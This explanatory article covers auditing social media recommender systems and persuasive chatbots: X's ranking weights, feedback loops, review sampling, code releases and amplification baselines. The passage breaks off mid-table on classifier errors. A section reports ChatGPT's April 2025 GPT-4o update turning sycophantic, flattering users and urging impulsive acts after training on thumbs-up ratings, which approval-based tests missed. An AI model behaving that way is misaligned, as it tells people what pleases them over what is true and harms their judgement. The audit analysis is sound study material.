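# Auditing recommender and persuasion systems: methods beyond manual inspection and written rules

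## How feeds and persuasive chatbots decide what people see

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items for each user, usually by predicting how that user will respond. These systems fill the feeds of Facebook, TikTok, YouTube and X, and pick films on Netflix and products on Amazon. A persuasion system is an AI system that is meant to change what a person believes or does, or that does so in practice, such as a chatbot that argues for a political candidate. An audit is a planned test of how such a system behaves, designed to answer a stated question in a way that other people can check.

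*Transparency Mechanisms for Social Media Recommender Algorithms* (Knott, Pedreschi and colleagues, 2022) compares recommender systems to personal newspaper editors, who choose for each reader what to print and what to leave out. Both select what a person sees, but an editor reads the stories and has opinions about what readers ought to know, while a recommender system works mostly from records of what people clicked, liked and watched. According to figures the paper cites, more than half the world's population used social media, and internet users spent over two and a half hours a day on it.

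### From the pool of posts to the feed

X, formerly Twitter, has published much of the code behind its "For You" feed, so it is the easiest large platform to describe in detail. Its design is fairly typical. In *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023), the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan judged that the similarities between the big platforms' systems far outweigh the differences.

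When a user opens X, the system fetches their recent likes, replies and reposts, and the list of accounts they follow. It then gathers candidate posts from two main sources, according to X's documentation (2026). One is a store of recent posts from followed accounts. The other is a search across the whole platform for posts from accounts the user doesn't follow. One neural network converts the user's history into a long list of numbers, another does the same for every post, and the search returns the posts whose numbers match the user's most closely. This matching is rough but fast enough to run over an enormous collection. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an outside reader's AI-assisted walkthrough of the August 2026 code, each request yields a few thousand candidates.

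Filters then remove duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen, the user's own posts, and anything from an author the user has blocked or muted. After ranking, another filter removes spam, deleted posts and violent material. The system selects 50 posts but shows only 35, so that these late removals leave no gaps. The late filter is stricter with posts from authors the user does not follow, so it can drop a post from that user's feed and leave the same post in a follower's feed.

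Between the two rounds of filtering, a model estimates the probability of each action the user might take on each candidate post, such as liking it, replying to it, reposting it, opening the author's profile, blocking the author or reporting the post. X's documentation from May 2026 lists fifteen such actions, and the August code has about sixty predictions. Narayanan summarizes the task as asking what similar users did when they saw similar posts. Engagement here means recorded actions such as clicks, likes, replies, shares and watch time.

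Past behaviour provides most of the information about which users are similar, largely because there is so much of it. Narayanan roughly estimates that someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years leaves records on over half a million videos. Patterns in these records can also serve as proxies for facts the user never supplied. Some Black Netflix users complained that the thumbnails they saw seemed to match their race, and Netflix replied that it does not ask for race. Both can be true, because a system can infer something close to race from viewing history alone.

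Despite all that data, the systems are poor at predicting whether a user will engage with any single post. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, users on most platforms engage with less than 1% of the posts the system recommends, and TikTok users with a little over 5%. The systems are much better at finding posts that will do well with a large audience or a particular niche.

### The score

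A list needs a single order, so the system has to turn many probabilities into one number. It multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

score = Σ (weight × predicted probability of the action)

Actions the platform wants to encourage have positive weights. Blocking, muting and reporting have negative weights, so a post ranks lower when the model predicts one of these responses.

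This worked example uses three actions. The weights are X's from August 2026, as reported by the Russian security news site SecurityLab (Antipov, 2026, *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, "Copying a link is worth 40 times a like"). The probabilities are invented. One post is a holiday photo and the other is a jibe at a politician, both from accounts the user follows.

| Action | Weight | Photo: probability | Photo: contribution | Jibe: probability | Jibe: contribution |
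| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Like | 0.5 | 20% | 0.100 | 4% | 0.020 |
| Reply | 5 | 1% | 0.050 | 5% | 0.250 |
| Block author | −31.2 | 0.1% | −0.031 | 0.4% | −0.125 |
| **Score** | | | **0.119** | | **0.145** |

The jibe ranks first, even though this user is five times as likely to like the photo and four times as likely to block the author of the jibe. If the weight on replies drops from 5 to 4 and everything else, including the model's predictions, stays the same, the photo ranks first, with a score of 0.109 to the jibe's 0.095. The order flips at a reply weight of about 4.3.

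The weights apply to the predicted chance of each action, not to counts of actions. The chance that a viewer will report a post is on average more than a thousand times smaller than the chance of a like, so without a large weight it would hardly affect the score. When X released these numbers, people divided the weight on a report (−234) by the weight on a like and wrongly concluded that one report cancels 468 likes.

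X adjusts the scores after adding them up. A second post by the same author keeps 62.5% of its score and a third keeps 43.75%, and no post keeps less than 25% under this rule. Posts from accounts the user doesn't follow keep 75%. If the jibe had come from such an account, its score would have dropped from 0.145 to 0.109, and the photo would have won under the original weights. X may also raise one post by a little-known author to around fifteenth place. Another step separates similar posts, and the software that places adverts can move posts again.

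A trained model produces the probabilities, but people choose the weights and change them. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a running commentary on X's releases, a user named Mick reports that the weight on "not interested" went from −43.2 in August 2026 to −55.72 by early December, with the like at 0.708. Facebook made a much larger change. In 2018 it adopted a score called "meaningful social interactions", which it presented as a way to favour friends and family over media and brands. The score weighted a reshare 30 times as heavily as a like. In 2019 the company found that viral posts were much more likely to contain misinformation and other harmful material, and in 2020 it cut the reshare weight to 1.5. Comments kept a high weight, and Narayanan suspects that the cut moved the advantage to posts that start arguments, though he had no internal documents to confirm it.

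Platforms base the score on engagement because they can record actions such as clicks immediately. They may care more about whether people are still using the platform next year, but they cannot trace that back to a single post. They still have to choose which action to predict. Until 2012 YouTube ranked videos by how likely people were to click, and sexualised thumbnails spread across the site. It then switched to expected watch time.

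### The feedback loop

A recommender system uses the clicks it collects as training data for later rankings, but users can only click on what the system has shown them. As Knott and colleagues describe the problem, a system that chooses the order of the feed also influences what it later learns.

Suppose a user would click on 10% of the cooking videos and 10% of the football videos they were shown. The system starts with a small sample and, by chance, estimates 10% for cooking and 8% for football, so it puts cooking at the top and never shows football. The user clicks on 10% of the cooking videos, which confirms that estimate, but the system gets no new data to correct the one for football. After a month, the logs accurately record that the user watched cooking videos and no football.

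Position makes this worse, because people tend to click on whatever is near the top of a list. Engineers try to correct for both problems. They try to separate the effect of a post's position from the appeal of the post itself, and they reserve some places for material the user has no history with, to test whether the system's low estimates are right. TikTok does a lot of this.

Knott and colleagues worry that the loop may lead users into narrower and narrower kinds of content, in directions they would not otherwise have taken. If people also have a slight taste for angry or hostile posts, repeated updates could build on it. They cite a theoretical analysis by Google DeepMind that clearly shows the narrowing. That analysis does not measure a real platform, however, and Knott and colleagues wrote in 2022 that the public had very little data on what happens to real users. A system may also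 score better by changing what users want, which is a different problem from learning their preferences badly and requires a different kind of test.

Authors see which posts spread and make more like them. One former social media producer recalled posting divisive material on purpose because it drew comments. Changing a feed's ranking weights can therefore alter what people write as well as what they see.

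### What a chatbot does differently

A chatbot generates new text rather than ranking existing posts. It runs on a large language model, a neural network that produces text a fragment at a time. The model computes a probability for every possible next fragment, the software picks one, and the process repeats. Language models and feed-ranking models are closely related. X adapted its ranking model, which outputs probabilities for existing posts, from Grok-1, a language model built by its sister company xAI.

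A chatbot generates each answer when somebody asks for it, so an auditor can't sample existing answers the way they can sample posts on a platform. Two people who type the same question may get different answers, since the choice of each fragment of text usually involves some chance, and the same person may get a different answer tomorrow.

Each chatbot reply depends on the conversation so far. If someone objects that a study is out of date, the next message can address this. A feed can only respond by choosing a different post, which was written for a whole audience. The company or campaign that runs the chatbot can also steer it with standing instructions that the user may never see. A few lines of such instructions are enough to turn a general assistant into an advocate for one side.

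Training also influences what a chatbot says. Developers first train the model on a very large body of text, then adjust it with ratings. A rater marks the better of two answers to the same question, and further training makes answers of that kind more likely. The ratings may come from paid staff, other AI models, or users who press a thumbs-up button. When they come from users, approval is used like engagement in a feed, as a quick, plentiful and easily recorded substitute for something harder to measure, such as whether the answer was any good. But people approve of answers that agree with them as well as answers that are right, and a thumbs-up doesn't distinguish between these reasons.

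### Supply, exposure, behaviour and belief

An audit can examine four things, and much of the confusion in public argument about feeds comes from treating evidence about one of them as evidence about another.

| Level | In a feed | In a conversation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Supply | Posts available for the system to show | Everything the model could write in reply |
| Exposure | Posts that appeared on the user's screen | Messages the user received |
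| Behaviour | Clicks, likes, replies, shares, watch time | Replies, ratings, and actions such as donating or signing |
| Belief | What the user comes to think or want | What the user comes to think or want |

The content posted on a platform differs from what people see, even when their feeds contain only accounts they follow. Instagram reported that in 2016, before it began ranking the feed, users missed 70% of the posts in it. Counting the extremist videos on a site therefore does not show how many people saw one.

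The gap between exposure and behaviour is even wider. If users act on fewer than one recommended post in a hundred, a data set of likes and shares leaves out nearly everything they looked at. Behaviour also reflects both the system's choices and the user's. Someone who watches ten videos about a conspiracy theory may have followed recommendations or searched for them.

Logs don't directly record what people believe. A reply can express agreement or fury, and the formula above gives it the same weight either way. Learning what people think requires asking them. Facebook surveyed users about which posts were "good for the world" or "bad for the world" and trained a model on the answers. Posts with higher reach were more likely to be bad for the world. The first version of the model that demoted such posts worked, but people opened the app less often, so an audit that looked only at behaviour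 would have rated that version a failure. In early 2021 the company deployed a weaker version.

### Four terms from statistics

*Random assignment* means that chance decides who gets which treatment. Suppose researchers flip a coin for each of 20,000 users to decide whether that person gets an algorithmic feed or a chronological one. The two groups will be alike on average in age, politics and everything else, so any later difference larger than chance would produce comes from the feed. Platforms constantly run experiments like this, which they call A/B tests. The result can depend on how long the test runs. Facebook found that sending more notifications raised engagement in the short term but lowered it over a year.

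If 43% of the algorithmic group and 40% of the chronological group read a political article in a given week, the difference is 3 *percentage points* (43 minus 40). The relative increase is 7.5% (3 divided by 40). Reports that give only the relative figure can make a small effect look large.

A *confidence interval* shows how far chance could have moved the result. Here the 95% interval runs from about 1.6 to 4.4 points. If researchers repeated the study many times, about 95% of the intervals they calculated this way would contain the true difference. With only 1,000 people in each group, the interval would run from about −1.3 to 7.3 points. That range includes both zero and large differences, so the smaller study could not rule out that the feed had no effect or that it had a large one.

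The *standard deviation* measures how widely people's scores spread around the average. In a bell-shaped distribution, about two-thirds of people score within one standard deviation of the average. Researchers use it to compare results from different questionnaires. If ratings of the opposing party on a scale from 0 to 100 have a standard deviation of 20, a shift of 2 points is 0.1 standard deviations.

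## What reviewing posts, writing rules and reading code can and cannot show

Companies and regulators mostly check feeds and chatbots by having people read samples of the output, or by writing rules about what may appear. Reading the source code is rarer, since few platforms publish any. All three methods find real problems, but they have limits that extra effort doesn't remove.

### Reviewing items by hand

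If a reviewer checks the posts behind 1,000 views drawn at random from a platform's logs and finds no violations, the share of all views that show a violating post could still be as high as about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, the chance of drawing 1,000 clean views is 0.997 to the power of 1,000, or about 5%. A rate of 0.3% is 3 million views of violating posts per billion. In general, n clean items put the upper limit at about 3/n, so lowering the limit to one view in 100,000 would take 300,000 clean items, or 2,500 hours of review at 30 seconds each.

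The sample also has to come from views rather than posts. For example, a platform might have a million posts, of which 100 break the rules. If each of those 100 gets 10,000 views and every other post gets 100, violations make up 0.01% of posts but about 1% of views. A reviewer who samples posts would then report a violation rate about a hundred times lower than the one users encounter.

When violations are rare, reviewers' mistakes can outnumber the real cases. If 100 posts out of 100,000 break a rule, a careful reviewer might catch 90 of them and wrongly flag 1% of the harmless posts, which comes to 999. Only 8% of the flags would be correct, and the measured violation rate would be about eleven times the true one. A second reviewer who is equally careful, and whose errors are independent of the first's, would agree with the first on 98% of all posts but on only about 4% of the posts that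 at least one of them flagged. An audit that reports only the overall agreement rate hides this. Real errors also tend to coincide, because the same jokes and quotations fool many people, so a second review removes fewer errors than this arithmetic suggests.

More reviewers and better training would reduce all these errors but would do little about harm that comes from the order and number of items. For example, a fifteen-year-old might pause on a video about cutting out sugar. The next day her feed has a few more like it, such as a runner's breakfast, a before-and-after photo and a calorie count for a school lunch. By the end of the week, 120 of the 200 videos she sees are about eating less. A doctor who saw the whole week might well be alarmed, even though each video is lawful and within the platform's rules, and a reviewer who saw it alone would be right to pass it.

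Pooled samples also hide this feed. If one user in a hundred gets it, and the other ninety-nine see such videos 4% of the time, the videos make up 4.6% of all views. To find the problem, an auditor has to keep each person's items together and in order. The auditor also needs to know something about the person, since the same 120 videos might not harm a nutrition student.

Still, people notice things that nobody set out to measure. In September 2020 a Twitter user posted a picture of Barack Obama and Mitch McConnell, and the site's automatic cropping cut out Obama. The post spread, and Twitter switched the cropping system off. According to AlgorithmWatch's *How researchers are upping their game to audit recommender systems* (2022), later tests found that the system did favour some skin tones and was also biased by age and disability. Agathe Balayn, then a doctoral researcher at Delft University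 of Technology, told AlgorithmWatch that users can find harms that even a well-meaning company would not have thought to test for. One picture can't establish a bias, because the crop might have been a fluke, but it gave Twitter a specific problem to test for.

Automated measures depend on human judgement too. A classifier that estimates how much of a feed is hostile is trained on posts that people have labelled, and auditors can find its error rate only by comparing its output with more labelled posts. If the labellers mislabel ironic posts, the classifier will probably repeat their mistakes across many more posts.

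### Writing rules about content

A content rule specifies only which items are allowed. The recommender system determines which allowed item a person sees first and how many of one kind they get.

Facebook could change which posts its feed favored without changing its content rules. Its 2018 change to "meaningful social interactions" gave reshares a weight of 30, and in 2020 the weight was 1.5. In an invented example, two posts both follow the rules. A family photo has a 20% chance of a like and a 0.1% chance of a reshare, while a one-sided, alarming story about crime has a 5% chance of a like and a 2% chance of a reshare. If a like is worth 1 and only likes and reshares count, the crime story ranks higher under the 2018 weight, scoring 0.65 to the photo's 0.23. Under the 2020 weight, the photo ranks higher, scoring 0.20 to the crime story's 0.08.

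In the same case, Facebook's software had no direct measure of whether an exchange was meaningful, so it applied the rule by counting comments and reshares. Once people were writing posts to provoke comments, the counts were still accurate, but they had become a worse guide to what Facebook said it wanted. X appears to have a similar problem. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) reports a study finding that X's feed wrongly treats outrage as interest.

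A regulator could instead write a rule about distribution, such as one capping dieting videos at 10% of a teenager's feed. Somebody then has to define a dieting video, and a classifier has to apply the definition billions of times. Creators can repackage the same advice as "wellness" or "discipline". Even if they don't, a ranking model that has learned what the teenager watches will find similar videos, whatever they are called.

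A proxy can also stop measuring what it was chosen to measure when circumstances change. A blue checkmark on Twitter once meant that the company had confirmed an account as authentic and notable, but on X it comes with a paid subscription. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) found that the published formula for an account's reputation still gives verified accounts the highest possible starting weight. The published code does not settle whether the formula now counts paid checkmarks as verification. If it does, a rule meant to reward trustworthiness rewards accounts for paying.

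A rule's name does not reveal its criteria either. X's code refers to posts that Grok, xAI's language model, has labelled "slop" or "low quality", but does not define either term. Bekavac and Mayer warn against guessing from names, citing a list of blocked websites in files from Meta's AI agent Muse. The list is named "safety blocklist" and includes the New York Times, the BBC and the Associated Press.

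Platforms can also enforce a rule without removing anything. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* (2023), Narayanan wrote that companies increasingly push down posts that their classifiers mark as borderline, without telling the author. Someone who knows the written policy and can see that the post is still up would wrongly conclude that nothing had happened to it. In August 2026 X began letting people who had posted at least ten times in the past month download a file of the labels on their posts and account. This helps authors more than auditors, who would need such files from many people.

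Some rules work well because anyone can tell whether a company has broken them. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to offer at least one feed that does not rely on profiling. An inspector can open the app, look for the option and check whether the feed changes with the user's behaviour. The DSA also forbids adverts based on profiling with sensitive data such as political opinions. A ban on a particular terrorist video is even easier to enforce, because staff can compare uploads with the original. Enforcing such rules doesn't require agreement about what a good feed looks like, but they only set a minimum standard, and most arguments about feeds concern material that easily meets it.

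### Reading the code

Reading source code might avoid these problems, because the code should contain the ranking rules, but few researchers have had the chance to do it. Bekavac and Mayer cite a 2025 review of 176 algorithm-auditing studies, only one of which inspected source code, and that study dealt with news apps. X is the main exception among large platforms, having released source code several times since 2023.

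Twitter (now X) first released its recommendation code on 31 March 2023. The final ranker was a neural network. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) describes how it used several thousand facts about the user, the author and the post to predict the chance of a like, a reply and so on. Engineers chose those inputs, known as hand-engineered features, and set the weights that combined the predictions. Twitter stored the weights outside the code because it changed them often, so it had to publish them separately, and it soon updated the file. It did not release the trained models, the user data behind them or, for most kinds of rule-breaking, the code for training the classifiers that detect it. Without these, nobody outside Twitter could work out why a given post had reached a given user.

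The most important find in Twitter's code release was probably a readme file with the weights for each type of engagement, according to *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm?* from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics. Jeff Allen, a former Facebook data scientist, spotted the file, which showed that a reply counted for far more than a like or a retweet. The code also showed that Twitter multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by 4 for their followers and by 2 for everyone else.

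A post's score only decides its order in a feed, so, as Narayanan explained, multiplying the score by two to four does not multiply the audience by the same amount, though many readers would assume it does. Quadrupling the score of a post already at the top of someone's feed changes nothing, while doubling the score of one just below the cut-off can take it from no view to one. The post's further reach depends on how people respond. Only the company could know the average effect on reach, and only if it had run an experiment.

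X's next large update came in September 2025. To audit it, Bekavac and Mayer had to find their way through about 615,000 lines of code. They started from the finished feed and followed each decision backwards, to the component that made it and then to whatever supplied that component, until the trail ended or left the release. They set aside any code that the running feed never calls. Anthropic's Claude models helped them trace references from file to file, and they checked every claim against the code themselves. They sorted what they found into four classes:

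| Class | What a reader can establish | Example from X |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fully inspectable | Exactly what the component does | The filter that drops posts more than 48 hours old |
| Parameter-dependent | What it does, but not how strongly | The cut to posts from accounts the user doesn't follow: 25% by default, but X can override it |
| Interface only | That a decision happens, and what comes out | The labels that Grok attaches to posts |
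| Opaque | Only a name | The internal list of "evergreen" posts, which get extra routes into feeds |

The parts that matter most to users were the least visible. Bekavac and Mayer found 13 places where working code depended on something X had not published, including the ranking models and Grok's instructions. The release named 30 ranking weights, all with a default of 0.0. Those defaults would give every post a score of zero, so the real values must come from settings outside the release.

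They also found 36 references to settings that existed only in leftover code from 2023. One of these settings controlled a filter against posts from "competitor" accounts. Someone searching the files for wrongdoing could easily find that filter and report that X suppresses its rivals, even though the 2025 feed never runs it.

One of Grok's labels sorts posts into left, right and neutral. A code comment marks the label as for metrics only, and no filter or score in the published ranking code uses it. But the system has an option, off by default, to log how many posts of each kind it served to each named viewer. The code cannot show whether X has turned this option on, or whether an unpublished system reads the logs.

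Even if X published the Grok model and its instructions, an auditor could run it on the same post and get a different label from the one X used, because Grok's output can vary from one run to the next. To check a past decision, the auditor would also need the label X stored.

In January 2026 X published a completely rewritten system and announced that it had "eliminated every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics". Engineers no longer choose which facts about a post should predict a like. Instead of thousands of such facts, the new model takes the sequence of posts the user has liked, replied to or shared. People at X still set the weights, the penalty for repeated authors, the adjustment for accounts the user doesn't follow, and the filters. The documentation for the May 2026 version lists all of these.

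X's 2023 ranker already used estimates of how likely a user was to like or share a post. Ruggero Lazzaroni, a researcher at the University of Graz, described a bigger change in Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026), saying that the old system counted actual likes and shares while the new one estimates their likelihood. The change that matters to an outside reader is the loss of the list of inputs, which at least showed what the engineers thought was relevant.

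Gregor Wiedemann of the Leibniz Institute for Media Research argues in *Code of X's Algorithm Published* that the new release reveals less than the old one, because preferences that were once readable in the code can now be inside the trained model. If angry posts get the most replies, the model may favour them even though no engineer wrote code to do so. This is plausible, but nobody could check it from the January code because the trained model was missing.

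X's code release left out the weights, the training data and the code for adverts, PPC Land (2026) noted, even though Elon Musk had promised to include the advert code. X said it had left out the weights "for security reasons". John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told Engadget that the release gave a pretence of transparency and that outsiders could not use it for an audit.

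The May 2026 release partly met this complaint. It contained a small trained model, about three gigabytes in size, that anyone can use to run the whole process from search to ranking. It also added code for placing adverts and classifying posts. A researcher can now feed in an invented history and see the resulting ranking. This helps in learning how the parts fit together and in catching outright bugs, but it is weak evidence about the feed on people's phones, which comes from a different model. Narayanan warned in 2023 that data matters much more than code here. Two different programs trained on the same behaviour records will generally act more alike than one program trained on two different sets. X had still not released the training data or the weights it used in practice.

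X released the model's weights in August, along with the filtering code and more of the model's configuration. The published code grew ten to fifteen times larger, according to the TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. Keith Coleman, X's vice-president of product, said that outsiders could run the ranker. Pensler reported in *Auf GitHub*, on the German site ComputerBase, that unnamed researchers had seen the code before its release.

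The new numbers also differed from the old ones. In 2023 a reply weighed 13.5 and a like 0.5, so a reply counted for 27 likes. (Engadget gave the figure as 27 retweets, but a retweet weighed twice as much as a like.) By August 2026 the reply weight was 5 and a reply counted for 10 likes. None of the releases from September 2025 to May 2026 gave a usable figure, so anyone still relying on the 2023 numbers could not check whether they were current.

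Publishing weights may also help people game the feed. Narayanan doesn't think this is a good argument for secrecy, because platforms can detect gaming and make their systems harder to exploit. But he doubted that Twitter had kept enough engineers to do this.

Even a complete release would not show whether X runs the code it publishes. Musk promised in July 2026 to invite outside reviewers to check this, according to TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026) ("Musk: X goes fully open source"). They would have to check the settings as well as the code, and X changes the settings often.

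Code is most useful alongside evidence about what the system does. Several studies have measured which posts X's feed amplifies, but measuring the output does not show which component is responsible. Reading the code helps identify the components that could be. It also lets a researcher request something specific, which is far better than asking for "the algorithm". For example, to learn whether paying for a checkmark still increases reach, Bekavac and Mayer suggest asking X to score matched posts with the author's verification switched on and off.

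### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI chose to rely on statistical tests over human judgement and a written rule when it updated ChatGPT in April 2025. It began releasing a new version of GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, on 24 April and finished the next day. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive acts. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

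*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2 May 2025) gives the fullest account of what went wrong. The update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial alone. OpenAI initially assessed that together they weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. An inspector who approved each change separately could have missed their combined effect.

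Before the launch, OpenAI ran automated tests of maths, coding, chat and personality, and the results generally looked good. Its safety tests dealt mainly with direct harm by malicious users. In an A/B test, a small number of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. Experienced staff also talked to the model, in what the company calls "vibe checks".

OpenAI wrote that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during this hands-on testing, although the company had been discussing the risk for a while. Some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style, and some said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. None of the pre-launch tests measured sycophancy, so the company had to weigh favourable numbers against testers' vague unease. It launched the model because users had responded well, and later described that decision as "the wrong call".

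The A/B test results were weaker evidence than they looked. The test counted thumbs-up ratings, preferences between pairs of answers, and how much people used the product, and the new training signal also came from thumbs-up ratings. A model trained to win approval should do well on a test that measures approval, whether its answers are better or just more agreeable. A larger test would not have solved this problem, because it would only have narrowed the confidence interval around the same misleading result.

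OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's written rules for how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy, but no step in the launch process checked the new version of the model against that rule.

OpenAI watched early usage for two days after the release, and by Sunday it could see that something was wrong. Late that night the company changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

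OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in the preceding year, but it did not say how often testers had felt similar unease about versions that turned out fine. It is therefore hard to know how much weight the testers' doubts deserved, and this case alone is not enough to conclude that such doubts should always stop a launch. OpenAI did promise to let them block a launch even when the metrics look good, and to add sycophancy tests to its checks. In a simple sycophancy test, the model gets the same question with and without a user's mistaken opinion, and the tester counts how often its answer changes to match that opinion.

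## Choosing what to measure and what to compare it with

An auditor who suspects that a feed pushes toxic content has to decide what "pushes" and "toxic" mean before collecting any posts. Otherwise the tests may miss the problem, as OpenAI's tests did with GPT-4o. In *A cross-domain framework for auditing algorithms* (Harpenau, Abbasi and Wiewiorra, 2025), an auditor first describes the risk and the part of the system that might cause it, then picks a method and indicators, and only then plans how to collect and label data.

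To turn the suspicion into a number, the auditor has to fix five things. For an invented platform, the choices might look like this:

| Choice | In the example | An alternative |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unit | One post shown to one user | One user's whole day |
| Population | Adults in Germany who open the app every week | The heaviest 1% of users |
| Period | Four weeks in March | The week before an election |
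| Outcome | The post insults or threatens a person or group | The post contains a swear word |
| Baseline | A chronological feed | Any of several others, compared below |

Any of these alternatives could change the answer. A feed might show vicious content mainly to its heaviest users while most adults see mild content, and friends swear at each other without meaning to insult.

Auditors need to define even what counts as "shown." *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Belli and colleagues, 2021) counted a tweet as shown if at least half of it stayed on the screen for half a second. The researchers couldn't try another definition because Twitter's engineers had built this one into the app. For a chatbot, the unit might be one reply or a whole conversation, and the baseline might be the previous version of the model.

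### Relative amplification and absolute lift

Suppose the auditor finds 40 toxic posts per 1,000 in the chronological feed and 56 per 1,000 in the algorithmic feed. There are two common ways to express the difference:

relative amplification = (rate in algorithmic feed ÷ rate in baseline) − 1 = 56 ÷ 40 − 1 = **+40%**

absolute lift = rate in algorithmic feed − rate in baseline = 5.6% − 4.0% = **+1.6 percentage points**

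Someone who sees 200 posts a day would get about 11 toxic ones instead of 8. If toxic posts were a hundred times rarer in both feeds, relative amplification would still be 40%, but the same person would see only one extra toxic post a month. Relative amplification describes how strongly the system favours a kind of content, while lift better shows how much more of it people see. Readers can work out either figure from the other if a report also gives the baseline rate.

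Huszár and colleagues introduced the relative measure, though they counted people rather than posts. When Twitter began ranking its home feed in 2016, it left a random 1% of users on a chronological one. The researchers calculated the proportion of these users who saw at least one tweet from a given party on a given day, did the same for a sample of users with the ranked feed, and divided the second proportion by the first. The second proportion was 167% higher than the first for Canada's Conservatives and 43% higher for its Liberals.

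Counting people who see at least one post works for fairly rare content, but it would fail in the toxic example. If toxic posts are spread evenly, more than 99.9% of people who see 200 posts a day will see at least one toxic post in either feed. This measure would show almost no amplification, even though the share of toxic posts is 40% higher.

Amplification can also differ between a party and its members, because a person who sees tweets from two politicians in the same party counts only once for the party. Suppose two parties have two politicians each, and every politician reaches 100 people in the chronological feed and 150 in the ranked one, so each politician's amplification is +50%. For each party, 100 people see both politicians in the ranked feed, so the party reaches 200 people there. If one party's politicians had separate audiences in the chronological feed, that party reached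 200 people there too, and its amplification is 0%. If the other party's politicians reached the same 100 people in the chronological feed, its amplification is +100%. Huszár and colleagues found a discrepancy of this sort. The mainstream right had higher amplification than the mainstream left in six of seven countries, but there was no significant link between an individual politician's amplification and party.

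Adding a constant to avoid dividing by zero can distort comparisons between small rates. *Auditing Political Exposure Bias* (2024) compares how often accounts on X appeared to left-leaning or right-leaning test users with a baseline of how often they appeared to politically balanced ones. Its formula adds one to both rates. If an account appears once per 1,000 tweets in the baseline and three times per 1,000 in the other feed, the formula gives an increase of 100%, but the real increase is 200%.

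### Amplified compared with what?

Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2022), in *What Will “Amplification” Mean in Court?*, argue that the word is too ambiguous to use in law, partly because it requires a comparison with a feed that usually doesn't exist. The algorithmic feed in the example always has 56 toxic posts per 1,000. With invented rates for five baselines, its amplification ranges from +124% to −20%:

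| Baseline | Toxic posts per 1,000 | Relative amplification | Question it answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chronological feed | 40 | +40% | What changes when the platform ranks posts and adds accounts the user doesn't follow? |
| The same candidate posts in random order | 50 | +12% | What does ranking add once the system has gathered its candidates? |
| Posts users say they want | 32 | +75% | Do people get more toxicity than they would choose? |
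| Everything posted on the platform | 25 | +124% | Do toxic posts get more than their share of views? |
| Users in France | 70 | −20% | Do German users get more than French users? |

The chronological feed is the most popular baseline, but it is less neutral than people often assume. Stray and colleagues point out that it rewards accounts for posting often, has no defence against spam, and can contain more borderline material than a ranked feed. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026), which models such a feed mathematically, helps explain why frequent posting is rewarded. Over a long enough period, the exact order of posts stops mattering and each followed account gets attention in proportion to how much it posts, so if angry people post most, they also get the most attention in the baseline. In that model, whom people follow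 also had to be guessed from whom they had recently engaged with, so the baseline leaves out accounts that someone follows but never responds to.

On YouTube or Spotify, a list of every new upload would be useless. Even on Twitter, users with chronological feeds saw tweets that people with ranked feeds had retweeted, and Huszár and colleagues think this made the measured differences too small. People writing tweets had also adapted to ranking by then, so we can't infer from the comparison what Twitter would have been like if nobody had a ranked feed.

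Comparing a feed with a random ordering isolates the effect of ranking only if the auditor shuffles the posts the system considered for each user, and usually only the company has that list. A random draw from the whole platform instead includes each kind of post roughly in proportion to its share of all posts there.

One problem with comparing a feed with the supply of posts is that most posts come from obscure accounts and would get few views under almost any system. To allow for this, *Evaluating Twitter's Algorithmic Amplification of Low-Credibility Content* (2023) compared tweets with similar engagement from authors with similar numbers of followers. This makes the comparison fairer, but extra views bring extra likes, so matching tweets on engagement can remove part of the amplification the study is meant to measure.

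Few auditors know what users would choose for themselves, though *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023) compared Twitter's feed with people's stated preferences.

A comparison between groups of users is easier to arrange. *D4.1 Audit execution and evaluation methods* (2026), from the Slovak institute KInIT, describes an audit of TikTok adverts that used this approach. Researchers took the share of adverts that matched a simulated user's interest and subtracted the share of adverts on that topic shown to accounts of the same age with other interests. The difference, in percentage points, is the lift. It is a good test of whether TikTok targets people, but it could miss a doubling of beauty adverts for everybody.

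An account can also be its own baseline. *Dynamics of Algorithmic Content Amplification on TikTok* (2025) used the rate of videos matching a simulated user's interest before any significant amplification began. This baseline will tend to be low because the period ends when the rate starts to rise, so it is a good idea to show a second baseline too, as the study does.

The choice of baseline should depend on the decision the audit is meant to inform. If a regulator wants to know whether people would see less abuse by switching to a chronological feed, the chronological baseline is the right one despite its faults. To learn whether last month's update made things worse, the auditor needs to compare the current system with the previous version. Stray and colleagues add that someone has to decide how large a difference counts, for example 10% above the baseline. An auditor who decides this after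 seeing the results can make almost any difference look important or trivial.

### Correcting for classifier errors

Large audits usually use a classifier to count posts. Suppose it catches 90% of toxic posts (its sensitivity) and wrongly flags 5% of the others (its false-alarm rate).

| Per 1,000 posts | Chronological feed | Algorithmic feed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Toxic posts | 40 | 56 |
| Toxic posts flagged | 36 | 50.4 |
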